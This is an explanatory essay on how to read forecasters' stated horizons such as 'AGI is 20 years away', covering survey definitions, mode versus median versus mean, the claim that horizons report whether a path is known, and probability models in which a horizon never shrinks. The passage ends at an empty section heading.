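# What "20 years away" reveals: how to interpret forecasters' stated time horizons

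## What a statement like "20 years away" can mean

A stated time horizon is the number of years a forecaster says remain until some technology arrives, as in "human-level AI is 20 years away". Engineers, executives and scientists have given such horizons for fusion power, flying cars, vaccines and thinking machines, usually in round numbers. The number is sometimes a prediction of timing, which is how most listeners take it. But a speaker can also use it to admit that nobody knows how to build the technology yet, or to put a figure on a hunch, and then it would be a mistake to count on the technology arriving in that year.

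Even when "human-level AI is 20 years away" is meant as a prediction, a listener can't check it or compare it with anyone else's without knowing which event the speaker has in mind, how likely the speaker thinks it is to happen by then, and whether the speaker allows that it may never happen.

### Which event

Surveys about "human-level AI" have asked about many different things. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, a catalogue first published in 2015 and updated since, lists their wordings. A 1972 survey asked about computers with "intelligence at adult human level". Later ones asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or when a machine would pass the Turing test by passing for a person in conversation. AI Impacts points out that people who say "human-level" may or may not mean that the machine works as cheaply as a human or closely resembles one.

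The usual term now is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the think tank RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts, but its working definition is a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people, on a scale where 100% means AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%. A few months later, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argued that generally intelligent systems already exist by "reasonable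 standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and by those standards the right horizon is zero.

Two narrower terms come from the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases the instructions tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself the qualification, such as jury duty. As defined, the two events are nearly the same, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. However, other surveys have used HLMI to mean a machine that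 can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than every task.

A stated horizon also depends on what counts as arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the capability, while economists tend to forecast the change in the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

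Any definition leaves some vagueness. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see on a mountain ahead of them. From the valley, they can sensibly ask when they will be inside it, but as the mist thickens around them, they may not be able to agree on when they entered.

### What probability

A speaker who has settled on an event still doesn't know what year it will happen. If her beliefs are definite enough, she gives some probability to next year, some to the year after, and so on. These probabilities form an arrival-time distribution. It can be drawn as a curve with years along the bottom, where the height shows how likely the event is to arrive in each year. Adding up the probabilities for every year through 2040 gives the probability that the event has happened by the end of 2040.

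A stated horizon reduces that curve to one number, which could be the mode, the median or the mean. The mode is the single most likely year, where the curve peaks. The median is the year by which the running total reaches 50%. The mean is the average of all the possible arrival years, each weighted by its probability.

If the curve were symmetrical, the mean, median and mode would coincide. Curves for future inventions rarely are, because an invention can't arrive before today but can arrive very late, which gives the curve a long tail on the right. The tail pulls the mean far to the right and the median part of the way, while the mode stays near the start.

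Here is an invented example. A forecaster in 2026 thinks arrival is as likely before 2046 as after it, so her median wait is 20 years. Her uncertainty runs in multiples: she gives a wait of under 10 years the same chance as a wait of over 40, about 24% each. The standard curve for this kind of belief is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. With median $m$ and spread $\sigma$, its mode is $m e^{-\sigma^2}$ and its mean is $m e^{\sigma^2/2}$. Setting $m = 20$ and $\sigma = 1$ gives:

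| Number she quotes | Horizon | Arrival date | Her probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | about 7 years | 2033 | 16% |
| Median | 20 years | 2046 | 50% |
| Mean | about 33 years | 2059 | 69% |

A forecaster can truthfully say "7 years", "20 years" or "33 years" without changing her beliefs, though she would sound like an enthusiast if she said 7 and a sceptic if she said 33. Her 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of her probability, runs from about 2032 to 2098, and a reader couldn't infer that range from any one of the three numbers.

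Real forecasts have this shape. Ord describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for AI that transforms the world, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord thinks summarising Kokotajlo's forecast as "4 years" would mislead, because nearly everyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years". He writes that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they will take it as a median.

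Mixing up the summary numbers can also make a forecast seem to have changed more than it did. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, complained about this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, had compared the group's old modal year with new figures based on medians and reported a delay. On a curve with a long right tail, the mode usually falls earlier than the median, so comparing an old mode with a new median shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind.

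In conversation people rarely say which number they mean, and they may not have decided. The short forum note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* describes an initial assumption that people were quoting the mean, and a later guess that most were quoting the median. A commenter replied that they usually think in modes, which makes their timelines sound shorter. Survey answers can be ambiguous too. A few early surveys asked for a prediction without attaching a probability, and AI Impacts finds it unclear what the participants took that to mean. They may have given the year by which they thought arrival was 50% likely, or something else.

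### If it never comes

The forum note also raises a difficulty with the mean. Suppose the forecaster in the table gives a 1% chance that the thing never arrives, perhaps because of a catastrophe or a permanent ban. Her mean now includes an infinite wait, so it is infinite or undefined, however small that chance is. She can still give a mean for the cases in which the thing does arrive, but she should say so. The mode doesn't change, and the median gets later as the chance of non-arrival grows.

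"20 years away" can mean "it will come, in about 20 years" or "if it comes at all, it will take about 20 years". Careful questioners ask about likelihood and timing separately. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), researchers asked a panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI exists. They then asked in which year this would happen, supposing that it does. They also had to define "AGI", and did so in much more detail than a casual speaker would. The system must be on sale, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labor.

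Speakers also leave out the conditions behind their forecasts. Grace and colleagues told people answering the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Someone who says "20 years" in conversation may be assuming the same thing, or may have already allowed for disruptions such as wars and recessions.

### Horizons and arrival dates

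A horizon is the number of years from a forecaster's statement to the predicted event, and the arrival date is the year of the statement plus the horizon. On any one day, the two carry the same information. But if a forecaster says "20 years away" throughout a career, the horizon stays the same while the arrival date moves one year later each year.

Suppose Anna says "2045" every year and Ben says "20 years" every year. They agree only in 2025. By 2035, Anna's horizon is down to 10 years, while Ben's arrival date has moved to 2055. Both can claim to be consistent, Anna about the date and Ben about the number of years remaining.

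Kokotajlo's record, as the AI Futures Project lists it, shows how easily tracking only a forecaster's horizon or only his arrival date can hide a change in the other. His median year for AGI was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025, so his horizon shrank by about two years. By January 2026, his median was the end of 2030. (The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved its timelines slightly earlier.) If "2027" means the middle of that year, his horizon was a little under five years in both December 2022 and January 2026, although his arrival date was now about three and a half years later.

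### Five readings

It is often doubtful that a speaker has something like a distribution and is quoting a number from it, as the discussion so far has assumed. Slate's *When Is That Breakthrough Technology Coming?* (2017) collected 81 predictions from press releases and articles, nearly all with a horizon of "five to 10 years". The speakers used much the same phrase for quite different purposes. A stated horizon can be read in at least five ways.

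1. It is an estimate of timing. The speaker has some idea of when the thing will arrive and reports it, as when Jan Vinjé said in 2013 that a norovirus vaccine would take five to 10 years, "probably closer to 10". Call this the timing reading.
2. It is a report on whether a path is known. Abidemi Bolu Ajiboye gave five to 10 years in 2017 for a system that lets paralysed people control their muscles by brain signals, and explained that it needed no significant new discoveries. On this pathway reading a short horizon means "we can see how to do it" and a long one means "we can't", a principle that the webcomic xkcd once turned into a joke translation table.
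3. It is a rounded report of a vague belief. The speaker feels that the thing is fairly near or fairly far and reaches for a familiar number, which may be how five to 10 years came to be "a long way off" for regrown ear hairs and "definitely on the horizon" for surgical robots.
4. It is a plan that depends on money or effort. In 2006 Howie Choset said that snake-like rescue robots might be five to 10 years from use, "depending on funding".
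5. It is a statement chosen for its audience. Ford's managers, who in 2000 would not tell reporters when new safety gear would go into mass production, a common tactic among carmakers guarding against competitors, conceded only that some of it could be 5 or 10 years away.

Slate's explanation of the phrase fits the last of these. According to Slate, five to 10 years is close enough to excite people and far enough off that almost nobody will hold the speaker to the prediction.

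A plan may differ from an estimate even when the money is certain. In the discussion under Ord's essay, one commenter describes a project that would take four months if written out step by step, but that should be estimated at six because something always goes wrong. Someone who says "four months" is describing the planned steps, not predicting when the project will finish.

The timing and pathway readings are harder to separate than they look, because someone who sees no way to build a thing should, other things equal, expect to wait longer for it. A defender of the pathway reading can therefore accept that horizons contain some information about timing. They claim that the number comes mostly from the speaker's confidence in a way to build the thing, and that the speaker has done little or no separate reasoning about years.

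The other readings don't exclude each other either. All five could be true of a researcher who says on a panel that human-level AI is 20 years away. She doesn't see how to get there with present methods, so she rules out five years. Other hard problems in her field took a few decades, which gives her some basis for a date. If pressed, she would privately guess anywhere from 15 to 30 years, and 20 is the round number in that range. She assumes that funding will continue, and she would not have said 50 with her funders in the audience.

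A listener can judge how much each of these contributes by asking what would change the forecaster's answer. If a convincing new method would immediately cut her estimate to five years, the "20" mostly reflected the lack of a known route. If she would have said "40" to colleagues in private, much of the difference came from her audience. And if she says "20" again after ten years with little progress, the number was probably never an estimate of when the event would happen.

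## The claim that a horizon reports whether a path is known

On the pathway reading, a forecaster who says "20 years" is reporting whether she can see how to build the technology, translated into years by a convention that her listeners partly share. She says "five years" if only engineering remains and "ten" if she has the main idea but not all the parts. If she can't see how anyone would build it, she picks a number large enough to allow for what she doesn't know, such as 20 or 50.

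A forecaster whose horizon reflects whether she knows a route needn't be dishonest or badly informed. She may know her field better than anyone, and her number may describe its state well. But once a listener knows how confident she is in a route, the number of years adds almost no information. For example, an engineer who has already said "I have no idea how to do this" tells the listener nothing more by adding "so, 50 years".

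A popular version of the claim is xkcd comic 678, a joke table that translates researchers' estimates of when a new technology will reach consumers. "Five years" means that the researcher has solved the interesting problems and thinks the rest is "just business". "Ten years" means that the inventing isn't finished. "25+ years" means "It has not been conclusively proven impossible." None of these translations contains a date. The comic's hover text adds that a technology "20 years away" will stay 20 years away indefinitely. This follows from the table, because if the horizon depends only on what researchers know, and they learn nothing new, it stays the same. The row for "The fourth quarter of next year" doesn't fit the pattern because it is a joke about corporate plans. It means that the project will be cancelled in six months, so the most precise horizon is the least reliable.

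### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this claim in 2017, in reply to people who had proposed putting off work on AGI safety until AGI was clearly close. He said that no clear sign would ever come, and that experts would go on calling AGI distant until shortly before it arrived.

He begins with history, arguing that important technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they appeared, sometimes even to the people who later built them. His main examples are Wilbur Wright on powered flight and Enrico Fermi on the nuclear chain reaction.

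Yudkowsky's explanation is that "fifty years" expresses the thought "Well, I don't see how to do the thing", which feels the same whether the thing is fifty years away or two. He doesn't take "fifty years" as a sign that the thing is about to happen, because people also said that flight was decades away when it really was.

A breakthrough depends on the best ideas anyone has, but most people who comment on it have average knowledge for their field. A researcher who can't see a route therefore has little evidence about whether people on the leading project can. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Fermi knew how to build it three months before it ran. Yudkowsky supposes that physicists outside the project still felt it was fifty years away while it was running.

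When heads of AI laboratories wrote popular articles saying that AGI was decades off, Yudkowsky found that they usually had three reasons: they didn't know how to build it with present technology, they knew how much labour it took to get present systems to do anything impressive, and they saw every day how stupid those systems were. All three reasons are about the present. Yudkowsky also asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a single graduate student today to be able to do, in a week, anything the whole field could do with neural networks back then. The most common answer was five years. If that's right, someone who judges by how hard the work feels is estimating how long AGI would take with this year's tools, which nobody will be using in ten years.

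A forecaster could allow for better tools and still say "fifty years". Yudkowsky says that if experts were making such corrections, they hadn't written them down anywhere he had read. That is fair evidence about popular articles, but one wouldn't expect a short newspaper piece to contain a worked-out forecast.

How much the argument proves depends on a ratio that Yudkowsky doesn't estimate. Let $F$ be the event that an expert says "fifty years", let "near" mean that the technology will arrive within five years, and let "far" mean that it won't. Then

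$$\frac{P(\text{near}\mid F)}{P(\text{far}\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid \text{near})}{P(F\mid \text{far})}\times\frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{far})}$$

In the extreme version of the argument, experts say "fifty years" just as often shortly before arrival as long before it, so the middle fraction is 1 and a listener should ignore them. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that 90% of experts say it when the technology is far off and 60% say it when the technology is near. A listener who started with a 10% chance of "near" should lower it to about 7%. If only 5% of experts said it when the technology was near, she should lower it to about 0.6%. So the claim that "I don't see how" feels the same at any distance can be partly true, in which case a long horizon is weak evidence of a long wait.

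### The two-year question

Yudkowsky also describes an informal test he gave a panel of well-known AI researchers at a conference. Most of them had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years.

After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time scored between 50 and 60%. Within a few months researchers had reached about 70%, which didn't refute the prediction but was much of the way to 80%.

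Yudkowsky gave more weight to the panellists' silence than to their answers. He argued that anyone whose model of progress can show what will be impossible for decades should easily be able to name something that will be impossible for two years. The panellists had to start building such a model when he asked, so their "decades" can't have come from one. He thought they had been saying what was socially expected of sober scientists. He added that AI researchers in a survey had given very different dates for two nearly identical events, as one would expect if they had no settled estimate.

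The inference is weaker than it looks, because a person can be sure that a goal is far off without being sure that any one part of it is. Suppose AGI needs twenty separate abilities and each has an 80% chance of arriving in time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all twenty is about 1%. A panellist who believed this could confidently rule out AGI without being able to rule out any single ability. Asking for the *least* impressive impossible thing also makes the question harder, because the panellist has to find the exact limit of what is possible. The panellists also had a reason to keep quiet. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present, and Yudkowsky himself jokes that they knew Hassabis would have DeepMind do anything they named that was too easy.

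Still, the question is worth asking anyone who gives a long horizon. A forecaster with a distribution over arrival dates should already be able to say something about its early end, even if it is only "5% in two years, and here is what would have to go right".

### Work that can be counted and ideas that can't

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, explain why an expert can know a great deal about AI and still be unable to say when it will come. Their explanation, which doesn't depend on social pressure, distinguishes grind from insight. Grind is hard work and money, and people can estimate how much of it a job needs. Insight is a new idea that nobody has had yet.

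People forecast grind fairly well. Managers who aren't directly involved in a project are often good at judging how long it will take. The release dates that companies announce for video games are usually too early but rarely absurd, even though games take a lot of creative work. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, is the ultimate example of grind, because the efforts of thousands of engineers average out. When progress depends on insight, a forecaster has no quantity of work to divide by a rate.

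This strengthens the case for the pathway reading. If the route is known and only grind remains, a forecaster can arrive at "five years" by estimating the time each remaining step will take. If an insight is missing, there are no steps to add up, so the number must come from somewhere else. This also suggests that horizons should be more accurate for technologies with a known route. Armstrong and Sotala warn, however, that forecasters can't just assume that only grind remains. Many AI predictions took the form "AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power", and the forecasters often didn't argue that no new ideas were needed. Armstrong and Sotala considered scanning and simulating a human brain one of the few plans that came with a convincing case for this.

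Their example of an insight that nobody could schedule was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. They said only that a problem this old was probably not about to be solved. They thought AI was a worse case in one respect, because mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, while nobody could list the insights that AI would need.

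The proof came 14 years later, with AI. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement that Alpöge found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and proved it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

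In May, months before the proof, Howlett (2026), in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, quoted Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University: "nothing is happening, and I don't really expect anything to happen". James Maynard of Oxford had no good idea of how to get started. By August, Claude had made progress on a related problem, raising the proportion of zeros known to lie where Riemann expected them from 41.6% to 67.2%. Maynard was impressed, but told Scientific American, for *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Tao had said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics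 or a new connection between distant fields.

This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim than the stories he used. Journalists printed the remarks before the proof, the speakers were among the leading people in the field, and Armstrong and Sotala had picked the problem in 2012 without knowing how it would turn out. Three months before the proof, the speakers said they didn't see how to do it, much as they would have decades earlier.

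However, only Tao gave a horizon, of about 24 years, and he offered it as speculation. Maynard's claim was about the route to a proof, and he could have been right that the August methods didn't lead to one. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year, which is low but doesn't rule it out.

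Williams also mentions that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a 900-page proof without AI, and had shared work on it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking that draft. If the proof holds up, a few people knew of a route while prominent number theorists were telling reporters that there wasn't one.

The case also makes grind and insight harder to tell apart. In the August work, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and handed the checking to 60 subordinate agents, which looks a lot like grind. The November proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say how much it depends on a few new ideas. If machines can search for insights in bulk, forecasters may eventually be able to predict some insights from the amount of computing spent on the search, but one proof isn't enough to estimate a rate.

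### What Wright and Fermi said

The two stories at the start of Yudkowsky's argument are much harder to verify. He writes that Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and that they flew two years later. The story comes from Wilbur's speech to the Aéro Club de France on 5 November 1908, as recorded in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. Wilbur said the experience had shocked him into giving up prediction. Elsewhere he recalled predicting that people would fly one day, but not "within our lifetime".

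Orville remembered Wilbur saying a thousand years. The biographer Fred C. Kelly wrote in *The Wright Brothers* that Wilbur made the remark on the way home from the 1901 glider trials, and Orville read and corrected the manuscript. Time magazine has repeated the thousand-year figure, as has *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website. The site accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, so both versions have appeared under Yudkowsky's name.

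These are all recollections, and the speech came seven years after the conversation. Wilbur was 34 in the summer of 1901 and Orville was turning 30, so "fifty years" and "not within our lifetime" mean nearly the same thing. A thousand years is a different claim if taken as an estimate. A defender of the pathway reading might welcome the discrepancy, since it suggests that the exact number didn't matter. In Kelly's account, the brothers had just learned that they couldn't rely on their predecessors' work, and Orville said long afterwards that this meant they needed more knowledge, not that flight was impossible. On that account, the forecast expressed the loss of a known path as a number of years. But it was also a private remark Wilbur made when he was tired after a bad season, and he still went on to build another glider.

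The same companion page quotes a much better documented prediction. In 1903 the New York Times suggested that mathematicians and mechanicians might develop a working flying machine in one to ten million years. Its reasons included how long evolution would take to fit a bird for flight and the poor strength-to-weight ratio of available materials. The Wrights flew two months and eight days later. The article's writer evidently knew nothing of what they had learned since 1901, which fits Yudkowsky's point about people outside the leading project.

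Fermi's case contains no documented horizon. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The story comes from the later recollections of the physicist Leo Szilard. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", a colleague asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. He was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, and he gave no date. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said a year later that power from fission, if it was possible, would be fifty years off. That remark would directly support the argument, but Yudkowsky admits that he didn't keep the citation.

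### Are these cases typical?

Toby Ord used the same stories in his book *The Precipice* (2020), along with the physicist Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine". A forum reply to Ord and Yudkowsky that year went through the cases one by one. The writer agreed with much of their conclusion but thought the cases supported it less clearly than the two men implied.

According to the reply, Wilbur Wright's remark was a single private comment from years of work, so it is weak evidence about forecasts that experts make in public. If Fermi meant 10%, he may have been well calibrated, but only a larger set of his predictions could show whether he was. Szilard thought of the chain reaction so soon after Rutherford's dismissal because the dismissal provoked him into it. Rutherford may also have been playing the prospect down on purpose.

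The more serious complaint is that the cases were presumably found by looking for failures. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all drew on the same handful, and a person could find four such failures whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. In terms of the formula above, the cases show only that $P(F\mid\text{near})$ isn't zero, not that it is anywhere near $P(F\mid\text{far})$.

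Several commenters defended the cases. One argued that a forecaster who says "remote" and means 10% misleads listeners as badly as one who is wrong, so they still can't tell from such statements whether a technology is close. The replier answered that a listener can at least ask for a number, as Fermi's colleague did. The first commenter also said that Fermi's exact figure hardly mattered, because in 1939 he didn't have the facts that would have settled the question. Another commenter thought that a forecast like Rutherford's, which provoked its own refutation, makes technology look less predictable.

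Small samples were also defended on the grounds that someone with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a lot by weighing one. The replier agreed, but said that the sweet has to be picked from the packet at random. A different commenter avoided this requirement by counting. If flight and nuclear weapons are both among the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of those technologies took nearly everyone by surprise, however the examples were found. This seems right, and it is enough to make "experts say it's far off" a poor reason for doing nothing. But 2% is far too low to show that a long horizon is usually uninformative. The same commenter suggested a fairer sample, technologies that AI Impacts had selected for breaking sharply with past trends, which could be compared with what experts had said beforehand.

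Even a perfect sample of failed forecasts would not prove that a horizon shows whether a path is known, because an honest, careful estimate of timing can also be badly wrong. Testing that claim requires looking at how horizons change and what reasons forecasters give for them.

### What the pathway reading predicts

If a horizon reports whether a path is known, it shouldn't change until one is found. Without news, a forecaster with a date in mind should count down towards it, as Anna does with 2045, while one who means that no path is known should keep saying "20 years", as Ben does. A fixed horizon isn't proof, since someone who thinks that arrival is equally likely in any year should also give one. Similar numbers from many people, such as the AI predictions of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found, aren't enough either. The best evidence would be the same people, or the same field,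 repeating a horizon while giving the same account of what is missing.

Horizons should also jump when a route appears. If "50 years" means "no idea" and "10 years" means "we have the idea", forecasters have little reason to pass slowly through the numbers in between. Forecasts of the first general AI on the prediction site Metaculus have moved in something like this way. If Anyone Builds It gives the community's estimate as 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, so the horizon fell from 28 years to 15 in one year and to 10 the next. But someone estimating dates would also cut her horizon sharply if a method suddenly started working. The difference should show up before the news arrives, because she would already have given an early breakthrough some probability and could have said how much, while a speaker who was only reporting that she saw no route would have no such figure ready.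 This is why Yudkowsky's two-year question is useful here.

On the pathway reading, horizons should follow people's reasons more closely than the calendar, and this prediction separates the readings best. If one researcher in 1990 and another in 2020 both say that a key idea is missing, they should give similar horizons, which would put their arrival dates about 30 years apart. If both were instead estimating the date of the same event from similar evidence, their arrival dates should be close together and the later horizon much shorter. The pathway reading also predicts that two researchers speaking in the same year should give very different horizons if one thinks present methods will be enough and the other thinks they won't. If the second changes her mind about the methods, her horizon should move most of the way to the first one's. It would count against the pathway reading if horizons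 shrank steadily while the reasons stayed the same, or if people who saw no route at all could still give roughly accurate probabilities of arrival within two, ten and fifty years.

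## Doubt about whether, doubt about when, and horizons that never shrink

Two forecasters can agree on how long something would take to build and still give very different horizons if one of them doubts that anyone can build it. An estimate of timing should include that doubt, so a long horizon from someone who sees no route can be a well-reasoned forecast. So can a horizon that stays at 20 years for decades. Some simple models show when such forecasts are well reasoned and what else the forecaster has to believe.

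### Whether it comes and when it comes

Let $p$ be the arrival probability, the chance that the technology ever arrives. Let $F(t)$ be the chance that it arrives within $t$ years, supposing that it does arrive at some point. The overall chance of arrival within $t$ years is then $pF(t)$, and the median horizon is the $t$ that solves

$$pF(t)=0.5$$

Medical statisticians use the same formula for patients who may have been cured. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture cure model, in which a fraction $1-p$ of patients will never relapse and $F$ is the distribution of relapse times for the rest.

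Suppose that $F$ is exponential with a median of 20 years, so that $F(t)=1-2^{-t/20}$. This 20 years is the conditional median, the year by which arrival is 50% likely if the thing arrives at all. Solving for the overall median gives

$$t=20\log_2\frac{2p}{2p-1}$$

| Arrival probability $p$ | Overall median | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 50% | 82% |
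| 0.8 | about 28 years | 40% | 66% |
| 0.6 | about 52 years | 30% | 49% |
| 0.5 | none | 25% | 41% |

A forecaster who is certain of arrival says "20 years", and one who is 60% confident says "50 years", although they have the same schedule in mind. If the probability of arrival, $p$, is 0.5 or less, the cumulative probability never reaches 50% and there is no median. The median is much more sensitive to doubt than the probabilities are. Going from certainty to 60% confidence multiplies the horizon by about two and a half, while the chance of arrival within 20 years only falls from 50% to 30%. This is a good reason to ask about likelihood and timing separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its panel.

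Doubt can lengthen a forecaster's horizon even if she gives no probability to "never". Suppose a researcher thinks the median wait is 10 years if present methods work and 100 years if a new approach is needed, with both waits exponentially distributed. If she is 60% confident in present methods, her overall median is 20 years. If her confidence drops to 30%, it is 51 years. She has changed her mind only about the route, but her timing estimate has moved from "20 years" to "50 years", as it should. A link between confidence and horizons therefore doesn't by itself favour the pathway reading.

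$p$ is hard to estimate from experience. A patient who is still well when a trial ends may be cured or may relapse later, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that nobody can tell these cases apart unless the trial continues until everyone who was going to relapse has done so. In their example, a leukaemia trial with about 7.3 years of follow-up, the curve of patients who have avoided relapse, death and failed treatment is flat for more than a year at the end, which suggests that some are cured. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve is still falling. A technology that nobody has invented is like a single patient whose trial is still running. Its absence so far is consistent with both "never" and "not yet", so a forecaster has to base $p$ on something else, such as physical arguments or what happened to similar projects.

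Waiting does change $p$, however. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, use the example of a letter that is in a desk with probability 80%, and if so is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. With $n$ drawers, of which the first $i$ turned out to be empty,

$$P(\text{in the desk})=\frac{p(n-i)}{n-pi},\qquad P(\text{in the next drawer})=\frac{p}{n-pi}$$

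After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. The geneticist Raphael Falk had the same experience while waiting for a dean who might telephone between 10 and 11. By half past ten he thought the dean was less likely to call at all, but he was more nervous about anaesthetising the next bottle of flies, since a call would interrupt him and the flies would wake up. Falk and colleagues show that both reactions were justified.

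The chance for the next drawer rises because there is a last drawer. Technologies rarely have a last possible year, and without one a long wait lengthens the horizon. Take the forecaster with $p=0.8$, whose median is 28 years and whose conditional median stays at 20 years however long she waits. After 20 years without arrival, she has ruled out half of the probability she gave to arrival, so she should lower the chance that the technology ever arrives to two-thirds. Her median wait is then 40 more years. After another 20 years without arrival, the chance falls to 50% and she can't give a median.

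### The same horizon every year

The hazard rate is the chance of arrival in the next short period, given that the thing hasn't arrived yet, divided by the length of that period. Suppose it has a constant value $\lambda$. In each short stretch $dt$, a share $\lambda\,dt$ of the remaining probability goes, so the chance $S(t)$ of no arrival after $t$ years satisfies $S'(t)=-\lambda S(t)$, and $S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$. Setting this to one half gives

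$$\text{median}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

A median of 20 years requires $\lambda\approx0.035$, or about a 3.4% chance of arrival each year. After $s$ years without arrival, the chance of waiting at least another $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda(s+t)}/e^{-\lambda s}=e^{-\lambda t}$, the same as at the start. This forecaster should therefore say "20 years" today, and again after 20 or 40 years without arrival.

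A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the point with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls. After any number of failures she should still expect 20 more, including just before the roll that succeeds. She can predict that her last forecast will be far too long, but she can't do anything about it, because she doesn't know which one will be the last. (The 20 is a mean. The median is 14 rolls, as someone else worked out in the same discussion, apparently thinking that this refuted the first comment.)

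So a forecaster can say "decades" shortly before a technology arrives without being mistaken. If her hazard rate is constant, she says "20 years" equally often whether the technology is near or far off, so the likelihood ratio from Yudkowsky's argument is 1. Her horizon gives no information about whether this is the last year before arrival, but it does give the hazard rate. She could have used that rate to answer Yudkowsky's two-year question, putting the chance of arrival within two years at about 7%.

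A technology whose median arrival time is always 20 years away has a 1 in 8 chance of still not having arrived after 60 years. That is unlikely for any one technology named in advance, but people choose which technologies to joke about after seeing which ones are late. Out of eight independent inventions with this hazard rate, seven should on average have arrived within 60 years, and nobody gives horizons for those any more. People joke about the eighth because it has been "20 years away" for 60 years.

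The person who worked out the 14 rolls also objected that people can study AI research, unlike a fair die, and this is the model's weak point. Researchers run experiments, find out that some approaches fail, and get better tools, and most of this should raise or lower the hazard rate. If the horizon stays at exactly 20 years, either nothing relevant happened or the good and bad news cancelled out. That is believable over a few years in a stagnant field. In a field where a lot has changed, a forecaster who still says "20" should be able to explain which disappointments offset which discoveries.

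### Horizons that grow with the wait

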